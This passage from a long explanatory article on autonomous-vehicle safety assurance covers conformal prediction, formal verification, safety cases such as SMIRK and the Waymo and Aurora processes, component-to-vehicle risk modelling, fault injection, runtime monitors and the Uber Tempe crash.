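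The 95% is an average over all cases, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it need not hold for each subgroup. If a tenth of the pedestrians appear at dusk, the circles could contain 98% of pedestrians by day and only 68% at dusk, and coverage would still average 95%. If the company then moves the cars to an evening service where half of the pedestrians appear at dusk, coverage falls to 83%, even though the network is unchanged.

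Such a change in the data is called a distribution shift, and the guarantee lapses because the new error is no longer equally likely to take any rank. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds how much the guarantee weakens in terms of the distance between the old and new distributions of errors, but engineers can rarely measure that distance before they have data from the new conditions. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use a generative model to represent changed surroundings and a larger margin to allow for the model's inaccuracy. They have shown that this works in a simulator.

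The car can cause the shift itself. If engineers change its safety margins, it will drive differently and produce different errors. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points this out for groups of interacting machines. Rare failures also remain hard to cover, because engineers need at least 999,999 recorded cases to draw a circle that misses only one pedestrian in a million.

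### No formula for a pedestrian

The most serious objection to proofs about perception is that nobody can write down the region D that matters. Engineers want to prove that the network detects the pedestrian in every image that contains one, but no formula defines that set of images, for the same reason that no complete specification exists. Verification therefore starts from images that people have labelled. A proof can show that a detector that finds the pedestrian in one of these images also does so in all nearly identical images, but there is nothing useful to prove about an image in which the detector misses the pedestrian.

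These regions are also very small. Enlarging them does not help much because, as Ghalan and colleagues observe, a region large enough to turn a daytime image into a night-time one also contains images that no camera could produce. Their blends avoid most of those images, but an equal mix of a daytime and a night-time image is still not a realistic picture of dusk.

Some researchers put an image generator in front of the network, so that the region is defined by a few meaningful quantities. In the contest's distance problems, the inputs are the distance to the car ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) likewise uses a small set of underlying variables. The proof then covers every image the generator can make within the chosen ranges. But the generator is also a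 learned component, and if it never produces an image of a dark coat at dusk, the proof won't cover that case and no counterexample will show it.

### The arithmetic in the car

Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in the car. Mathematicians treat weights as exact numbers, but computers round them, so the result can depend on the order of the calculation. In a common number format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and drops the 1. Reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the same sum gives 1. Chips that work on many sums in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

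Szász and colleagues showed that this gap can hide serious faults. They built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave on particular hardware or software, and every verifier they tested could be fooled this way. Because these networks were designed to deceive, the result matters most when a supplier might be dishonest. In networks not built to deceive, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter mainly when the output is close to the limit. A margin, like the half degree in the two-neuron example, helps, but it proves the network safe only if the rounding error is also bounded. Szász and colleagues suggest using fixed-point arithmetic, where such bounds are possible.

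The contest has a small example of the same difficulty. On the 50 cruise control problems, α,β-CROWN scored 34 proofs, while two other programs scored 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one problem has both an accepted proof and an accepted counterexample. The rules permit this when a counterexample misses the exact limit by no more than 0.0001. Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample.

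### What is left to test

Supporters can accept all these objections and still argue that proof reduces the amount of testing. With the following-distance proof, engineers have to check only its assumptions, instead of finding out how often the car runs into the one in front over every combination of speeds, gaps and braking. The assumptions are that the brakes and response time are as stated, that front cars rarely brake harder than 8 m/s², and that perception rarely breaks its contract. A car on a busy road continually measures the gap ahead, so engineers can collect evidence about those measurements much faster than evidence about crashes.

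Prebet and colleagues describe a monitor that checks each action the planning network chooses against the proved formula and replaces unsafe ones with a fallback such as braking, so the planner itself does not have to be provable. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence in a car on this kind of simple subsystem. However, the monitor shares a perception system with the planner, so it cannot react to a pedestrian that system has missed.

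Counterexamples are useful too, even if the property they violate has little to do with crashes. Engineers can use the peak at 41% fog to choose which weather to simulate next, and a network's failures on slightly altered traffic signs to decide where to collect more images.

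## The case for a structured safety argument

Even the proof about following distance relies on test data about how well the car measures the gap, and engineers need a reason to think those data represent the streets where the car will drive. They have to combine several kinds of evidence, and somebody has to judge whether the combination is good enough. A safety case puts that reasoning in writing. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) quotes UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" case that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

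The nuclear, rail and aviation industries used safety cases long before car makers did. The main attraction of a safety case is that a critic can point to the exact step in the argument that fails, which is hard to do with a thousand pages of test reports.

### An argument for the crossing at dusk

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe on these streets". Engineers divide the claim into smaller ones, for instance by hazard or by component, and the rule they use to divide it is called a strategy. They keep dividing until evidence, such as a test report, can directly support each of the smallest claims. Assumptions are statements the argument relies on but does not support. A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument, because the claim may be false, the evidence may be wrong, or good evidence may not support the claim.

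In the crossing example, the hazard is that the car does not brake in time for a pedestrian at dusk. Part of a safety argument about this hazard on city streets at up to 50 km/h could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: the car can stop for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead if the detector reports her within half a second | Braking calculation and track tests | The road is wet |
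| Data: the test recordings represent pedestrians at dusk in the ODD | Counts by lighting, distance and occlusion | Nobody labelled clothing, so dark coats may be too rare |
| Test: at dusk, the detector is late for at most one pedestrian in 1,000 | 3,000 encounters with no late detection | The 3,000 encounters involve only 200 different people |
| Monitoring: the company will notice if the rate is higher in service | Lidar flags pedestrians that the camera detector reported late | Dark cloth reflects less laser light, so the lidar may miss the same people |

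The figure of 3,000 encounters comes from the zero-failure formula at 95% confidence, which assumes independent trials. If 200 people each crossed 15 times in the same clothes, the recordings provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials would.

If the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 24 metres to stop instead of 16, plus the 7 metres it travels during its response time. It would then hit a pedestrian 30 metres ahead even if the detector reported her instantly. A team that tested only the detector would not discover this, because the detector would meet its requirement. The engineers could lower the car's speed in the wet, require earlier detection or exclude wet roads from the ODD.

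*Risk Management Core* (2023) divides a safety case into a primary argument and a confidence argument. In this example, the 3,000 encounters belong to the primary argument, and the question of how many people they involve belongs to the confidence argument.

### SMIRK, a safety case in full

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case for a learned component. A Swedish research project published one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe the system and its safety argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and they released the code and data. SMIRK assists a human driver, so it is not an ADS, but its pedestrian detector raises the same questions.

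They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each of the last five ends with its own argument. Verification data must not have influenced training. AMLAS requires 34 documents, data sets and other items, even for SMIRK, whose ODD is only a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

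When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, called the safety cage, rejects objects that look unlike the training data. The cage is meant to prevent needless emergency braking. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses but cannot counteract needless braking, which Borg and colleagues therefore treat as a serious hazard.

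Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on about 209,000 images that had played no part in training.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images within 80 metres | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 metres | 0.21% | 0.015% |
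| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences within 80 metres | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone fails the third requirement. Adding the cage fixes this but raises the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, and SMIRK then fails the fourth requirement as specified. Borg and colleagues report that it passes because their results table uses a limit of 3% of sequences instead of 1%. Reviewers from all the partner organisations had formally inspected the project's specifications twice, but this did not prevent the inconsistency.

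More worryingly, of the 2,762 misses that the cage added across all distances, 2,546 were images of a construction worker. The final test also used a businesswoman and a child, while the training data contained three adult figures, none of them in work clothes. SMIRK keeps rejecting any object that the cage has rejected once, so a single wrong rejection could leave the worker undetected for the rest of the encounter. The log of known errors covers partly hidden pedestrians and distant children, but not the worker.

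In 25 complete braking scenarios, SMIRK braked at the first possible moment every time and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit the pedestrian at almost its full speed of 16 m/s. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to 3 m/s before the collision. All 25 scenarios count as passes, including the two collisions, because the requirement was only to start braking.

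Borg and colleagues say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and its results are not evidence of how it would perform on real streets. It is valuable because people outside the project can check its safety argument against the data and find errors that the project's reviewers missed.

### What the standards leave to the developer

Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, first published UL 4600 in 2020. Philip Koopman led the drafting. The standard requires an independently assessed safety case that covers the whole product throughout its life. It lists many hazards and pitfalls for developers to consider, but sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular test. According to *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025), the standard's requirements for machine learning include acceptable training and test data, validation that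 follows best practice, and robustness to variation in the data.

ISO has added two documents. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It requires developers to derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, manage data sets through their own life cycle, build an assurance argument and keep monitoring the component in service. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of a complete ADS at Level 3 or 4, including its safety case. It replaced an ISO report based on the eleven companies' *Safety First for Automated Driving*. A developer could use AMLAS for the detector's part of the argument, ISO/PAS 8800 to define the work on the detector, and UL 4600 to check the car's safety case.

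Schmitt and colleagues, most of whom work at the driverless-truck developer Torc, complain that such standards call for safe machine learning without specifying how to achieve it. They adapt failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which factories use to find weak steps in a production process. They divide the development of a learned component into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after deployment. For each step, a team lists what could go wrong, scores each problem for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get the problem's risk priority number.

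Suppose a data request omits dusk. The team might score this omission 9 for severity, 4 for frequency and 7 for detection difficulty, giving a product of 252. An automatic count of dusk images would make the omission easy to notice, which could reduce the detection score to 2 and the product to 72. These scores are rankings, so their product does not measure risk. A lethal but rare problem scored 10 × 2 × 2 gets the same 40 as a frequent nuisance scored 4 × 5 × 2. In 2019, the carmakers' FMEA handbook replaced the multiplication with tables that give severity the most weight.

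With this method, the team looks for mistakes made months before anyone tests the detector, such as collecting all the data in one season. *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026) reports that the method has since moved from a concept to use in practice. But like a scenario list, it covers only the problems the team thinks of.

### Who approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether to release a new version. One compares predicted crash rates with a human benchmark, and another compares the car's collision avoidance with a model of an attentive driver. Others cover cybersecurity, traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop where they shouldn't. The owner of each method reports the results to a steering committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation.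 A Safety Board approves the targets in advance and later approves the release. It can also limit the mileage, the cities or the weather conditions, or introduce the new version gradually.

The safety case documents this process and is a check on whether the process can be trusted. For every criterion, it must contain an argument that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it.

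Waymo does not add the twelve results together. Favarò and colleagues write that the risks cannot currently be combined into a complete numerical total, and that a single failing criterion seldom decides whether a release goes ahead, although single events have blocked releases. Their position is realistic, because a cybersecurity weakness and a crash rate have no common unit. But the paper does not give the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how bad a result has to be before the board refuses a release.

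Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, requires a finished safety case before launch. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) divides the argument into five parts: the truck must drive proficiently, fail safely, keep improving and withstand threats such as cyberattacks, and the company itself must be trustworthy. When a requirement passes its tests, engineers close the corresponding claim. If it fails, they can resolve or reduce the risk, or the Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, can accept it, so a closed case may still contain known risks. The board gives final approval, and the chief executive is ultimately accountable for safety.

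*Guiding the Industry* (Beuse, 2025) reports that Aurora had closed safety cases for several releases by October 2025. Beuse, Aurora's chief safety officer, emphasises the lowest-level claims, which hard evidence must support directly. Aurora has published the top four levels of its general framework, so readers can see what kinds of claims its cases contain but not how good the evidence is.

Taking responsibility for such claims is sensitive even in research. SMIRK's industrial partners were so wary of liability that the project removed most of the record of who contributed what.

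### What the auditors checked

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors read policy documents and interviewed staff to see whether the company applied them consistently. They found that the programme followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and met an international standard for assurance arguments. Waymo's account doesn't mention any tests of the driving system. A similar TÜV SÜD audit of Aurora in 2024 covered the company's safety management and included interviews with the chief executive and randomly chosen employees.

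In 2026, the safety consultancy Edge Case audited Aurora and came closer to examining the product itself. Over three months, the auditors reviewed the structure of the entire safety case and checked a sample of claims that they had selected themselves. They concluded that hard facts supported Aurora's claims.

Because the auditors checked only a sample of the claims, they could have missed an unsupported one. If a case had 500 claims and one was unsupported, auditors who checked 50 at random would have a 90% chance of missing it. They would do better to choose the most important claims, but Edge Case has not said how many it checked. Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though Edge Case says he has no influence over its reports. The audit took place after Aurora had begun driverless operation in April 2025, whereas Torc (2025) brought in Edge Case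 before its commercial launch.

### Why multiplying confidence misleads

A number for the confidence that an argument justifies would be very useful. Conservative Bayesian inference needs exactly such a number, t, and a safety case is the natural place to look for it. The obvious method is to estimate the confidence in each claim and multiply. If engineers are 95% confident in each of the four claims about the crossing at dusk, and the conclusion needs all four, the result is

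0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

That calculation assumes that the claims are independent. If all four would be wrong for the same reason, such as a badly chosen set of recordings, confidence in the whole argument could be as high as 95%. If at most one of them can be wrong at a time, it is 80%. The range is much wider with many claims. Multiplication also gives a lower figure when engineers divide the same argument into more claims. With 20 claims at 95% each, confidence falls to 36%, although the car and the evidence are unchanged.

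When two lines of evidence support the same conclusion, multiplying their probabilities of error can overstate the combined confidence, as it can with redundant sensors. When a simulation study and a track test each justify 90% confidence, the combined confidence is 99% if their errors are independent, but it stays at 90% if both rely on the same wrong assumption about braking.

A score calculated from the listed claims cannot account for a missing claim. For example, an argument that omits wet roads gets the same score whether or not wet roads affect safety.

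Even a justified 99% may be too little. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that a car fails in at most one encounter in 10,000, and know nothing about how it would behave if they are wrong. In the worst case it would then fail every time, so the probability of failure in the next encounter could be as high as

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101,

or about one in 100. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% of doubt. Real cars are not that bad, but the engineers need evidence to justify a lower limit.

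Researchers have proposed more elaborate methods, including networks of conditional probabilities and systems that distinguish doubt from disbelief. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these methods, found little evidence that any of them is trustworthy, and showed that they can produce implausible results. Until somebody validates such a method, engineers are better off listing the remaining doubts than combining them into one percentage.

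### "Paper safety"

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and failed to identify the design flaws that led to the fire. He warned that safety cases had encouraged "paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

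Nancy Leveson has long argued that safety cases are inherently prone to confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Favarò and colleagues accept that Waymo's format is open to this criticism. To address it, they add two columns to the table of arguments, one for the limits of each argument and one for the alternatives and why Waymo rejected them. The people who write the safety case are separate from those who run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

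These precautions should help, but requiring an author to explain why an objection failed does not replace having a critic who wants it to succeed. It would be more convincing to have a separate team look for defeaters, and to publish how many it found and which releases those defeaters delayed. The construction worker in SMIRK's results is an example of what such a team might look for.

Outsiders have much less information. Favarò and colleagues call their account "a methods paper, not a results paper", and Aurora's published framework stops at the fourth level. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect security details and trade secrets, so full publication is unlikely. An independent assessor with access to everything could partly replace public scrutiny, but the developer usually chooses and pays that assessor. A published report listing the claims examined, the defeaters found and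 the evidence rejected would be more useful than a statement that the case is sound.

There is also little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Britain introduced them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, but it reformed much else at the same time, so their effect is hard to isolate. Waymo's crash record doesn't settle the question either, because Waymo might have built an equally safe car without a safety case. The better argument for safety cases is that a company has to decide whether to release its system anyway, and others can examine its reasons more easily if they are written down.

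### Indicators that can reopen the case

A safety case soon goes out of date after launch unless someone revises it as the car and the roads change. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to the claims in the case. When an indicator crosses its threshold, engineers have to treat the claim as doubtful and re-examine it. Some recalls have forced the same kind of revision, but a good indicator should give a warning before anyone is hurt.

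Aurora gives hard braking as an example. A single instance may mean the truck avoided a crash, but a rising rate suggests something has changed, and the company investigates. Aurora also tracks system faults, reaction times and the distance its trucks keep from other road users.

The test claim about dusk could have its own indicator. If the detector is late for one pedestrian in 1,000, as the engineers claim, a fleet should record about 5 late detections in 5,000 encounters at dusk. The engineers could agree to reopen the safety case if the fleet records 11 or more. If their claim is true, a false alarm would occur in about 1.4% of sets of 5,000 encounters. If the real rate is four times as high, they would have a 99% chance of catching it within 5,000 encounters, long before a crash count could show a difference. They would also know from the alarm which requirement, recordings and tests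 to re-examine.

But the fleet counts a late detection only if the lidar detected the pedestrian first. If dark coats hide people from both sensors, the count will stay low while the car keeps missing them. The engineers need another way to find those cases, such as having people review a random sample of recordings from dusk, including those in which neither sensor detected anyone.

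## Do a component's errors predict the car's crashes?

A count of late detections is a useful warning only if late detections lead to crashes at a rate that engineers can estimate. Some engineers think they can estimate it, and they calculate the vehicle's failure rate from the rates of its parts, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. Werling and colleagues describe such a method for BMW's Level 3 system. Other engineers trust only the behaviour of the whole vehicle. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) argues that researchers can study a learned component's effect on safety only in a particular system and situation. In the paper's example, a detector mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck, but the car still keeps a safe distance.

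### What a detection score leaves out

Researchers usually rank detectors by mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported objects that exist, and recall is the share of existing objects the detector finds. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall for one class of object, such as cars or pedestrians, and mAP is the mean over the classes. mAP gives no extra weight to objects in the car's path, so missing a parked car 80 metres away can lower the score as much as missing a child 10 metres ahead.

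Position errors raise the same difficulty. If a truck is 20 metres ahead and one detector places it at 19 metres and another at 21, standard scores treat the two errors alike, but only the second overstates the free road ahead. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a score that is highest when the detected box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. They compared several scores with collision rates in closed-loop simulation. The correlation was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for a standard score that also counts errors in position and speed, and 0.93 for the average of that standard score and their own, so mAP accounted for about half of the variation in collision rates and the combined score for about 86%.

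*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses RSS's following-distance rules to decide which objects matter, and penalises a detector for missing those. On recorded drives, mAP was 0.37 and the safety score was 0.47. On a simulated rural road, mAP was lower (0.22) but the safety score was higher (0.58), so many of the errors there were evidently harmless.

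In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), the average change that a detector's errors caused in the planned path had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of collisions, well below the figures for scores based on mAP. One likely reason is that this average counts a one-metre change towards a pedestrian the same as a one-metre change away from her. The study used a single planner, however, and according to its conclusion, others may rely on different information about the same objects.

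These studies suggest that detection scores do help to rank detectors. Turning a score into a crash rate is much harder, as an attempt by Liao and colleagues illustrates. They wanted to know how many crashes roadside sensors might prevent at an intersection with 5.48 crashes a year. They assumed a straight-line relationship, with

slope = correlation × spread of crash rates / spread of scores.

Liao and colleagues set the correlation at −0.8 and the spread of detection scores at 5 points. For the spread of crash rates they used √5.48, or 2.34, which is the variation expected from chance alone in a yearly count of 5.48 crashes. The sensors raised the detection score by 7.5 points, so the formula predicted 2.81 fewer crashes a year, a reduction of 51%. But the slope should depend on how much crash rates differ between good and bad detectors, and chance variation at one intersection does not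 measure that. If the crashes at two identical intersections are added together, the same method predicts a reduction of 36%, even though the detectors are the same. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate relies on strong assumptions.

### From detection distance to injury rate

Werling and colleagues avoid this shortcut by modelling each step between the error and the injury. For a hazard that arises suddenly, they calculate

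injuries per hour = encounters per hour × chance that the car reacts wrongly × chance that this causes a collision × chance that the collision injures someone.

Their main example is a stationary vehicle that sticks out into the car's lane. For each sensor, the important quantity is the distance at which it detects the obstacle. Suppose the car is travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h) and its three sensors detect the obstacle at 35, 24 and 15 metres. The car brakes when two of the three agree, so it reacts at 24 metres. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car covers 8 metres and has 16 left. Braking at 7 m/s², it hits the obstacle at

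√(16² − 2 × 7 × 16) = 5.7 m/s,

or about 20 km/h. It needed 26.3 metres to stop. A pass mark at that distance would count this low-speed collision and a collision at full speed as the same failure, which is why Werling and colleagues keep the whole distribution of distances.

Engineers run experiments on a test track to find out what shortens the detection distance. In one illustration, they change one condition at a time over 100 experiments and conclude that the angle of the obstacle has no significant effect. When they instead run 96 experiments covering every combination of four conditions, they find that the angle does have a significant effect. The first set missed it because two effects of the angle cancelled out at low speed, and no experiment combined an angled obstacle with high speed.

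The engineers then simulate 100,000 encounters. For each one, they draw the conditions and the three detection distances at random, calculate the collision speed, and get the chance of injury from a model based on accident data. In the example, 5.6 encounters in 100,000 cause a severe or fatal injury. The car meets such an obstacle once every 50 hours, so the rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour, more than seven times the human rate for all hazards together. The designers therefore limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lane.

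The numbers are invented, but the example shows the main advantage of the build-up method, which is identifying what to change. The method also has gaps. Werling and colleagues know of no way to guarantee a complete list of hazards. Their injury rate leaves out ordinary coding errors, which they expect the development process to keep acceptably rare. They report that BMW's system is performing as expected in service, but they give no injury counts, so outsiders can't compare the prediction with the result.

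### Error bounds from learning theory

Engineers need an error rate for the learned component before they can estimate the whole system's failure rate from it. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose to derive it using learning theory, which gives a limit on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. They would use this limit in the hazard analysis of the whole system and compare the result with a tolerable hazard rate. If the limit were too high, engineers would collect more data and retrain the network.

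The PAC bound for a choice among K networks has a version that allows for training errors. With n independent examples and confidence 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

A small network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln K is about 22 million. With a million training images, the added term is 3.3. The formula's upper limit on the error rate is therefore at least 330%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. If the engineers instead test the finished network on a million fresh images, K is 1 and the added term falls to 0.12 percentage points.

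Newer bounds are much tighter than the classic one, but Kaindl and Kramer conceded in 2020 that they were still wrong by orders of magnitude. They suggested using the bounds to choose between networks in the meantime. Such a bound adds little for a detector that engineers can test on fresh data. It also doesn't address the harder steps of predicting missed pedestrians from errors per image, and collisions from missed pedestrians.

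### Two channels and a shared cause

The build-up method saves the most testing when a car has redundant parts. Suppose two perception channels each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour, and the car is in danger only if both fail. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Reliability engineers often allow for a shared fraction β of each channel's failures. With p as the failure probability of one channel,

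chance that both fail ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

If β is 1%, the first term is 10⁻⁶ and the second is 10⁻⁸, so the channels fail together about once in a million hours, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Making each channel ten times as reliable would improve the pair only tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

Mobileye's case for using redundant sensors to limit test data depends on this arithmetic. Testing two channels separately to verify that each fails no more than once in 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 failure-free hours per channel, whereas verifying a rate of one failure in 100 million hours for the pair directly would take 300 million. Using different kinds of sensor is a sensible way to reduce shared failures. For example, radar needs no daylight, so dusk does not affect it the way it affects a camera.

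Different sensors can have weaknesses in common. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar may both fail to separate a stationary object from its background. Rain both shortens the detection distance and lengthens the braking distance, so treating the two as independent understates the risk. BMW's method calls for training the three channels on separate data sets, which should help, but labellers following the same rules could introduce the same mistakes into all three.

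There is little evidence on how large the overlap is for driving networks. Werling and colleagues mention several models of dependent failures, but say the parameters are hard to estimate because the failures are so rare. To show with 95% confidence that β is below 1%, engineers would need to see about 300 failures of one channel, none of them shared by the other. If that channel fails once in 10,000 hours, this takes 3 million hours, as long as testing the pair directly for a rate of one joint failure in a million hours. Engineers can learn faster from milder errors, such as detections that come half a second late, if they assume that mild and severe errors have the same causes. They can also estimate the failure rates separately for rain and dry weather, which removes the dependence that rain creates.

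### Injecting errors on purpose

Fault injection tests the link between component and vehicle directly, by corrupting a component's output and observing what the car does. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), by researchers at the University of Illinois and NVIDIA, describes tests of two complete driving systems, one from NVIDIA and one from Baidu. Simulating all 98,400 possible faults on the researchers' list would have taken 615 days. A statistical model of how errors spread through the system picked out 561 of them in under four hours. When the researchers injected these, 460 left the car unable to stop within the free space around it. In one case, another car had cut in and reduced the safety margin from 20 metres to 2, and a sudden jump in the throttle command then used up the rest.

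By contrast, 5,000 random injections produced no such hazard. Most computing errors disappear quickly because the system recalculates everything many times a second and smooths its commands, and most moments on the road leave enough safety margin for a mistake. However, the two sets of injections are not fully comparable. A random sample of 5,000 from the list of 98,400 faults should have included about 23 of the 460 hazardous ones, so many of the random injections must have been milder, such as single flipped bits in the processor. The result also applies only to brief faults, because recalculation does not remove a lasting weakness, such as a detector's poor response to dark coats.

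Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, studied errors that look more like those of a learned detector. A simulated car had to cross a street where five other vehicles had right of way. The researchers ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 in which a program could alter the list of vehicles before the planner received it.

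| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with no injection |
|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing | 5.2 times |
| A region 40–60° wide is blank | 4.9 times |
| Positions are rotated by 5–25° | 2.5 times |
| A vehicle appears that does not exist | 2.2 times |
| The information is 0.3 or 0.6 seconds old | 1.8 times |
| All distances are wrong by the same random percentage | 1.5 times (compatible with no effect) |

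About 1% of the runs without injection ended in a collision, so even with a missing vehicle most runs ended safely. But these ratios understate the danger of an actual error, because many of the runs meant to test permanent errors had none. The program decided once at the start of each of those runs whether to inject anything, with a probability between 1% and 50%, and on average 82% of them contained no injected error. The experiment also had only one intersection, a simplified planner and no pedestrians.

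Such experiments measure how much each loss of a vehicle by the detector raises the chance of a collision, which the build-up method otherwise has to assume. Engineers can then multiply that increase by how often the detector loses a vehicle. However, the increase applies to only one planner in one kind of traffic, so they have to measure it again for every other combination.

### Forecasting a violation

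Most runtime monitors try to detect a component's wrong outputs while the car is driving, but the monitor built by Sharifi and colleagues predicts whether the component's outputs are about to make the whole system break a safety requirement. They tested it on a car that keeps its lane using only camera images, and on an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway and has to stay within 5 metres of it. For the aircraft, the monitor receives the component's recent outputs, the aircraft's recent distances from the centreline, and conditions such as cloud and the angle of the sun. It predicts a range of future distances and raises the alarm if the pessimistic end of the range exceeds 5 metres.

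The method worked best for violations that were imminent but still left the system just enough time to react. It treats the network as a black box, which suits a carmaker that buys its detector from a supplier. But the aircraft's distance from the centreline comes from satellite positioning, independently of the camera. City traffic has no comparable source for the distance to a pedestrian whom every sensor has missed.

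False alarms limit any such monitor. At ten checks a second, one wrong intervention per million checks would make the car brake needlessly about once every 28 hours. To avoid this, developers may make the monitor slower to act. Such a decision contributed to the first pedestrian death in a crash with an automated test car.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The human operator behind the wheel was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

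The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 100 metres away, and the system tracked her until the collision. But it classified her first as a vehicle and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue in the neighbouring lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was.

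Each time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Those positions would have shown an object moving steadily across the road. The system could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from movement observed while it continuously classified the object as a pedestrian.

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency because the developers worried about false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car would only sound an alert and slow gradually. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. A car at 41 mph needs about 36 metres to stop within the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. At that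 speed, the car covers 36 metres in about two seconds, and the system had been tracking Herzberg for almost three times as long.

Both camps can cite this crash. The misclassifications were component errors, and without them the car might have predicted her path. But the detector would have scored very well on a test that checked only whether it found an object at her position. A test that also checked the class would have counted "bicyclist" as an error for a woman with a bicycle, which is a minor mistake in itself. The mistake became dangerous because of two rules, one about position histories and one about braking, that a test of the detector alone doesn't cover. A build-up calculation could have included both rules, but only if somebody had recognised beforehand that they mattered. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to brake fully even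 when braking can only make a collision less severe.

### When one network does everything

An end-to-end network may not produce a list of objects to score or corrupt, but some do. SparseDrive, for example, is a single jointly trained network that outputs detected objects, predicted movements and a planned path. Liao and colleagues retrained it with more emphasis on the near side of each object. Its standard detection score worsened slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5, while the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell by 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%. Detection and planning are evidently still connected inside the network, even though the standard score worsened as collisions became less frequent.

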